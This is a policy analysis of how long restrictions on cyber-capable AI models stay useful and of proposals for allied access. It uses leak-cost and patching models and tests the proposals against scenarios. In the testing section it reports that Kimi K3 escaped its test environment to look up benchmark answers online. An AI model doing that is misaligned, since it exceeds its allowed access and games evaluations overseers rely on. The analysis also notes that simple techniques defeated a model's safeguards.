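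Anthropic agreed that its head start was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open releases look dangerous, but no obvious interest in conceding that a free model had nearly caught up with its own.

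Outside testing by the security research firm Irregular showed a larger remaining gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading models. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, also describes the model as near Mythos Preview but not equal to it.

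Moonshot then tried to give its next open model less skill at hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and practice environments. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
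| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Similar version without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot had kept the model's general programming skill, which probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. One developer's restraint also achieves little if a competitor publishes a stronger model. In November the testing company Vals found that DeepSeek was only slightly worse than OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model at breaking into networks, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

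Closed models have kept improving too. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built. A supplier may therefore still have a lead in December, but in newer abilities than those that justified restricting Mythos Preview in April.

### Small models and the FreeBSD flaw

Some of the abilities seen in April were less exclusive than they looked. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, an operating system. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight far smaller models could also spot it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

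AISLE had isolated the relevant code, so the small models did not have to search an entire operating system. Mythos Preview had located the flaw and written a working exploit without human help. Fort's test therefore shows that small models can recognise a serious flaw when someone gives them the code that contains it.

An attacker could automate pointing the model at code by cutting a program into pieces and submitting each one, but would then have to separate false alarms from real bugs. If the program has 50,000 functions and the model wrongly flags 1% of them, there will be about 500 false reports to check. A stronger model saves much of that work, so a restriction on bug-finding was worth something in April, but less than a restriction on building exploits.

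Developers can also combine public models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June that the Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that switches between them and says it matches Mythos. In the same article, Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, said China might well have very good models that it had not released. If so, a restriction may stop protecting against China's own hackers well before an open model catches up.

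### Anthropic's estimate

In April, Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's testing of dangerous capabilities, expected other developers to have models similar to Mythos Preview in six to eighteen months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, and it did as well on "The Last Ones" as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested.

Open-weight developers took about 143 days (4.7 months), counting from 7 April to the end of Z.ai's two-week delay, which is about six weeks less than the low end of Graham's range. Readers who think GLM-5.3 falls too far short of Mythos Preview could reasonably say that the range was right. AISI's Andrew Strait came closer. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in early June that Strait thought open models might be only five to seven months behind, which for Mythos Preview would have meant September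 to November.

### What the August framework leaves out

The US government's August 2026 framework asks companies to submit closed models for review before release, but does nothing about open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the unpublished text explicitly says it should not be read as restricting open models that are already public. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said such a framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it depends on developers wanting to cooperate with Washington.

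American officials have also considered a trade blacklist and a rule that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Either measure might keep American businesses away from these models, but neither would stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

China could do more to lengthen the lag. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a general programming model would count as such a tool, or whether publishing its weights would count as an export.

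### What a leak costs as the lead runs out

A simple model shows how a shrinking lead changes the cost of a leak. Suppose a restricted model leads open models by T months and the value of secrecy falls evenly to zero over that time. If a leak on the first day would cost L₀, a leak after t months costs:

L(t) = L₀ × (1 − t/T)

With a nine-month lead, a leak at month six removes one third (1 − 6/9) of the restriction's original value. The unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview in April had access from the day of the announcement, when a leak could do the most damage.

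The formula also helps to decide when to admit an ally. Let b be the harm the ally's defenders would prevent each month and r the monthly chance that the ally causes a leak. If the supplier admits the ally with x months of the lead remaining, the benefit is bx. The chance of a leak is about rx, and the average leak costs L₀ × x/(2T), because the cost falls evenly to zero. The net gain is therefore:

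G = bx − rL₀x²/(2T)

This is largest when x = bT/(rL₀), or when the ally is admitted on the first day if bT/(rL₀) exceeds T. Delaying admission makes sense only if a month of the ally's work prevents less harm than r × L₀. The partner considered earlier, with a 1.5% yearly risk of a leak, has an r of about 0.125% a month. If its work prevented at least 0.125% of L₀ each month, the supplier should admit it at once. If it prevented half that much, the supplier should wait until the middle of the nine months.

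In practice the value may fall suddenly when someone publishes an open model. It may also stay above zero afterwards, if the restricted model is easier to use or still better at exploits. The calculation is most useful as a check on officials who assume that delay does no harm. Delay reduces the risk of a leak, but it also leaves the ally less time to prepare.

### Patching and late admission

The head start a restriction gives defenders is only as valuable as the patching they complete during it. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 can still exploit any of them on a machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

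Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install a fix every h days. After d days, the share still unpatched is:

U = 2^(−d/h)

The table applies this to the best case, in which a partner finds and fixes the flaws on its first day with a Mythos model. It uses 28 August as the release date for GLM-5.3's weights.

| Start of access | Days before GLM-5.3 | Still unpatched if h is 30 days | Still unpatched if h is 90 days |
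|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, 7 April | 143 | 4% | 33% |
| Second group, 2 June | 87 | 13% | 51% |
| ENISA, by 10 September | None | 100% | 100% |

Average patching times fell by about 47% during 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund. But hospitals and power companies often cannot restart their systems whenever a fix arrives, so the 90-day column may be more accurate for them.

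ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 about two weeks after criminals could download GLM-5.3. For flaws that GLM-5.3 could also find, ENISA had lost its entire head start over criminals. The overall loss was smaller because the European Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July and Mythos 5 was probably still better at building exploits. By September, the delay no longer had any protective value, although it had looked cautious in June.

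Partners in the second group may have lost time as well. Three weeks after the launch, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, The Next Web reported. An official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power, which might have slowed the government's own use. If the objection delayed the expansion until 2 June, the newcomers lost up to 34 days, nearly a quarter of the lead. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less capable of finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders in April.

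### Nuclear secrets and classified records

American law has two approaches to how long information stays secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons has no set end date and stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would create no undue risk. That makes some sense for a bomb design, which can still help a new nuclear state after 50 years.

The drawback is that the law can keep protecting information that outsiders already know. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with similar information.

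Under Executive Order 13526, from 2009, officials who classify an ordinary record must also choose a date or event for its declassification. The usual limit is ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. An interagency panel reviews exemptions and hears appeals. The order does not apply to nuclear secrets covered by the Atomic Energy Act.

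A cyber-capable model needs a similar schedule with much shorter periods, because the ten-year limit is about 25 times as long as Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.3.

### What an expiry rule needs

The trigger could be based on export law. The Commerce Department can drop some national security controls when buyers can get a product of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, from outside the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 similarly exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

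For cyber-capable models, the trigger for loosening a restriction should be a measured score on each type of task. A single average would have been misleading for Kimi K3, which got more than halfway through a network attack but built no complete exploits. Suppose a restriction loosened once an open model reached 90% of the restricted model's score. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 would have met that threshold on CyberGym but not on ExploitBench, where it had about 71% of the leading American score. Allied defenders would then have gained access to bug-finding in September, while exploit-building stayed restricted.

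The testers should use private tasks, because developers can train on public ones. They also need secure test environments. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Testing also has to be quick. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out. Japan's AI safety institute published its own on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But the British and American institutes had released their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights, so a trigger can work in time if the developer allows early testing.

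A restriction needs a default end date in case the tests are late or inconclusive. Six months after the first partners get access would fit the lags of 2026, and for Mythos Preview that date was 7 October. An extension should require written reasons and last no more than three months. A new version should restart the period only if tests show a clear improvement. Otherwise a company that releases a model every two months could keep a restriction in place indefinitely. The rule should also require officials to decide on an allied application within a month, so that the lead does not run out while they consider it.

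The people who imposed a restriction are poorly placed to decide when it ends, because they will take the blame if something goes wrong afterwards. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it looks for flaws to use in spying. The British, American and Japanese institutes could take the measurements, and a named panel outside the NSA could decide whether to end the restriction. If the panel did not act within 14 days of a trigger, the restriction would lapse.

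At that point the government would stop objecting to access for vetted allied defenders. Opening the model to the public would be a separate decision, because an unskilled attacker can use a hosted service much more easily than a 320-billion-parameter model that needs expensive hardware. The government's rule would not bind the company, which might keep its own limits, so an ally would need the same expiry terms in its contract with the company.

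## Current proposals tested against past failures

An expiry date for a restriction is useful only if someone has the authority to apply it. As of December 2026, no body with both American and allied members has that authority over cyber-capable models. Researchers and officials have proposed several arrangements, from a discussion group to a joint project that would build the models. Most of these proposals came after the export order of 12 June.

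### A forum for disputes

The German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, proposes a working group where American and European governments and regulators would settle disputes over AI export controls early. It thinks the existing export-control groups are unsuitable because they require consensus, have too many members and update their lists too slowly.

The proposal has no decision rule and no penalty for a government that ignores the working group, so the group could turn out just as slow. It would also build mainly on an agreement between the United States and the EU to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules, but so far the two have only promised, as part of their trade deal, to pursue one.

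At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding rules on access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. The diplomats' "trusted partners" idea was narrower. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says the partners would have to accept conditions that suited Washington, and warns that this would divide the Western allies into layers. Because Washington would choose the partners and set their conditions, an ally would have little protection if American policy changed.

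### The European Commission's Blueprint

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, contains the most detailed plan for allied access. The Commission and ENISA will write a "Blueprint" advising AI companies how to give European organisations access to restricted models. It should contain criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, as well as security requirements. It should also encourage companies to give early notice of new access programmes, and explain what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, but no version appears to be public yet.

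The AI company would still decide whom to admit, because the Blueprint creates no new obligations. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, no new legislation will accompany the plan's nine measures.

The EU does have legal power over the same companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers help officials examine a model or keep a dangerous one out of Europe, but they do little for a Polish power company that wants to use Anthropic's Mythos.

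Buying access jointly may give Europe more influence. The Commission wants to explore this with member states, and a large contract could include notice periods and a duty to share information about incidents. Some evidence suggests that governments need this leverage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, a RAND study (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), found that governments in a simulated crisis had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. The study suggests using public funding and procurement to get more information. However, a contract could not make an American company break an American export order.

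### Changes to the American process

According to IAPS, an American AI policy institute, the NSA director must consult officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser before deciding which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government funds but other organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It also proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. Federal agencies would keep the final say. Companies could still decline to take part, because the framework would stay voluntary, in line with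 the general federal approach described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The federation argues that these research centres are independent because AI developers don't fund them, but the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. For allies, the published criteria would probably matter more than the assessors, because an allied ministry could see what it would have to show even if the first trusted partners were all American.

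*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls on Congress to create an agency that reviews the security risks of advanced models. The agency would have its own emergency powers, so that officials could match the remedy to the problem. Rasser also proposes a path towards mutual recognition with allies. For example, American and British officials could accept each other's test results.

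Rasser argues that the existing system is already open to capture by AI companies or politicians, which is what critics might fear from such an agency. In June, Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, and about a day later Anthropic received the order. It is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked the findings. An agency would at least have to examine such a claim before acting on it. But Congress would have to pass the law, and a president who disliked the agency could appoint a weak head or ignore its advice.

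### Building the models together

Belfield (2024) made a more ambitious proposal before any of these events, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and AI companies would train the most advanced models together at sites with extensive security. They would start with a pilot project, gradually increase investment as they learned from it, and later bring in the remaining separate projects.

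The proposal combines the partnership with three other institutions: national regulation, an international agency to monitor that regulation, and an agreement on advanced chips. Countries without certified regulation could not import those chips. This gives the scheme stronger enforcement than the other proposals, because few companies can make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

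Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of computing power, and accepts that much more efficient methods would weaken the case. Hacking ability is already hard to contain this way, since an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview within five months. Building the institutions might also take years or decades.

Allies would need to know where the models ran and under whose law. If the servers were in the United States, an order like the one in June could lock allied staff out of a model their own governments had paid for. The McMahon Act similarly cut Britain off in 1946 from nuclear research it had contributed to.

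### The case against restricting access

All these proposals assume that some models should stay restricted. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published while the June order was still in force, argues that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run.

One reason is that restrictions don't last. The essay cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It also argues that restrictions take money and attention away from patching and stronger defences. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. Third, restrictions let a few companies and officials decide who may use the best tools, and officials can use security reviews to punish a company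 they dislike. Finally, countries that fear an American cut-off may turn to Chinese models.

The first argument has held up well, since Mythos Preview's lead over open models was slightly shorter than Lambert's range. The argument about resources is weaker, because Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws while Mythos Preview was restricted, and nothing suggests the restriction caused the proposed cut at CISA. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. Its case is therefore stronger against long or secret restrictions than against a short one that defenders use to fix flaws. Spending more on patching would help allies under any of these schemes.

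### A flaw in grid-control software

Suppose an American power company with access to Mythos finds a serious flaw in software that controls electricity grids. A German company makes the software, and grid operators in five friendly countries use it: Australia, a close intelligence partner of the United States; Germany, Norway and Poland, which are NATO members; and India, which is non-aligned.

Only the plans of the European Commission and the Federation of American Scientists are specific enough to test on this case, and both leave a lot open:

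| | Commission's plan | Federation's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who may search for the flaw | European organisations that meet the Blueprint's criteria, if the AI company agrees | Trusted partners that meet NIST's criteria, if federal agencies agree |
| Who learns of it | The maker and national authorities, through existing disclosure procedures | The clearinghouse set up by the executive order |
| When | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
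| Who may pass it on | Depends on national disclosure policies | No new rule |

German and Polish grid operators fit the Commission's categories. It is less clear whether Norwegian operators do, because Norway is outside the EU and the Blueprint would have to specify whether "European organisations" includes Norwegian ones. Australian and Indian operators would have to apply to Anthropic directly. Under the federation's changes, access would depend largely on whether NIST counted a foreign grid operator as performing the same function as an American one.

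Who finds the flaw may matter more than either plan. The power company can tell the German maker the same day without asking any government. If the NSA had found the flaw, its report would probably be classified and would have to pass the US government's disclosure review before reaching the maker. Australia might then hear about the flaw early, while India might hear nothing until the patch came out. European law would not necessarily speed up disclosure, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, which does not cover a flaw that only a defender has found.

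The Commission also wants organisations with access to the same model to share what they learn. That could spread a warning quickly among them, but a small Polish utility without access would be left out, even though it runs the same software as they do.

In the RAND exercises, international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun, so the countries would need to agree on a timetable beforehand. The maker could send a temporary workaround to one national cyber emergency team in each of the five countries on the day it confirms the flaw. Each team could immediately pass the workaround to grid operators and their contractors. Only the finder and the maker would hold a working exploit. The maker would send the full description of the flaw later, with the patch.

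Some American officials would object to telling India at the same time as Australia. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each of the other four countries has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw before the patch is ready, and India has a 5% chance. If they leak independently, the risk of a leak is about 3.9% when only the four are told (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 8.7% when India is included (1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.95)). Adding one less secure recipient can therefore more than double the risk.

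Even so, leaving India out would expose its grid to anyone who found the flaw independently. Sending only the workaround would limit the harm from a leak. An attacker who saw a workaround such as "block outside connections to this service" would learn where to look but not how to break in. If even that gave away too much, the maker could delay all five warnings until the patch was nearly ready.

### Another order against all foreigners

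If Washington again barred all foreigners from a model as quickly as it did in June, the German Marshall Fund's working group would probably meet too late to prevent the order, though it could press for a faster repeal. The Commission's contingency measures would not prevent the order either, but they could help European organisations move to another model.

The Federation of American Scientists' criteria would not prevent it either, because the Commerce Department used export law, not the executive order. Rasser's agency has the best chance of preventing it, since it could test the claim and block only the dangerous task. But Congress would also have to limit the department's power to issue such an order on its own, or officials in a hurry could bypass the agency.

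### Shutting out an allied testing institute

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report from 24 September that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between that report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. AISI probably lacked access for longer, since it had already missed pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, which was released on 1 September.

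This kind of exclusion could easily happen again under the executive order's 30-day government preview, because a company could release a model as soon as the preview ends, leaving allies no time to test it first. The federation's outside assessors could lengthen the wait by adding another step. Mutual recognition would help more, especially if American and British testers worked at the same time and divided the tasks.

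AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should rely less on early access by supporting British testing companies and doing more research, for instance on ways to verify what an AI agent has done. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is already used by other national institutes and in the United States. Their proposal would keep AISI useful if it were excluded again, but AISI still could not warn British hospitals about a model it had not seen. The EU, unlike Britain, has the legal power to compel companies to share their models, and it plans its own testing capacity for 2027.

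### A leak through a contractor

RUSI has made the most useful proposal for preventing contractor leaks. It brought together about 40 experts to work out how outsiders such as model testers could safely get access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes a table that rates risks, such as stolen logins, as low, medium or high for different levels of access. It matches them with precautions such as limiting each role to the permissions it needs, dividing sensitive duties between people, and monitoring use. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* adds time limits on access and procedures for reporting incidents.

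These precautions would apply to the April leak of Mythos Preview, in which one of the unauthorised users worked for an Anthropic contractor. Narrow permissions and monitoring would probably have helped more than time limits, because that person still worked for the contractor. RUSI's framework is only advice, so a supplier would have to write it into its contracts and require partners to impose the same rules on their own contractors.

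Under the Commission's plan, ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a testing platform on which organisations can use their own access keys. Shared security rules should help less experienced organisations. But if the platform stored the keys, one break-in could expose many organisations at once, so the keys should stay with their owners.

### A quarrel about something else

An ally can also lose access during a dispute that has nothing to do with AI, much as Ukraine lost American intelligence in 2025 over peace talks. Even Britain faces this risk. *Burden sharing*, a paper from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, reports that American allies are beginning to lose trust in Washington, and that Britain has weakened its position there by how it responded to important American requests. It argues that the relationship can no longer rely on goodwill and ad hoc diplomacy.

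The German Marshall Fund's proposal could worsen this problem. It would make the working group part of a trade deal, so a tariff dispute might spread to AI access. Belfield's partnership offers more protection, because the project could lose money, staff and chips if it expelled a member. Rasser's agency would also help somewhat if the law required it to give a security reason for each restriction, although officials can usually find such a reason.

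### Results

| Proposal | Order against all foreigners | Testing institute shut out | Contractor leak | Unrelated quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Marshall Fund's working group | Too slow to prevent it | Could raise a complaint | No help | Trade link could make it worse |
| Commission's plan | Fallback only | Helps the EU from 2027, not Britain | Security criteria, not yet public | Fallback only |
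| Federation's changes | No help | Could lengthen the wait | Helps if the criteria cover contractors | Makes favouritism easier to spot |
| Rasser's agency | Strong, if Congress limits export orders | Strong, with mutual recognition | Little help | Some help |
| Belfield's partnership | Depends on who controls the machines | Members could test their own models | Secure sites help, but more people need vetting | Makes expulsion costly |
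| Stimson Center's approach | Opposes such orders | Little help | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| RUSI's framework | No help | Makes it safer to admit testers | Strong, if contracts require it | No help |

### What the proposals leave open

An ally that loses access through no fault of its own would still have no one to appeal to. The German Marshall Fund's proposal would give it a place to complain, and the agency Rasser proposes might give American companies a fairer hearing. But a foreign hospital or ministry also needs a way to challenge a decision without depending on the company that sold it the service.

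None of the proposals would stop a US president from using access to a model as leverage in a trade dispute or a war. A treaty could allow cut-offs only for security or misuse, but the United States would give up an advantage and would want something in return. Allies could offer early warning of flaws they find in American software, or guaranteed supplies of chip-making equipment, an industry in which the Netherlands and Japan are strong.

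The grid example also shows that rules for access govern who may use a model but don't meet the main need of a country outside the scheme, which is to know what the model has found. A duty to warn all affected countries by a fixed deadline would help India without giving it access to the model. The duty would have to bind American agencies too, or they would leave out the flaws most useful for spying.
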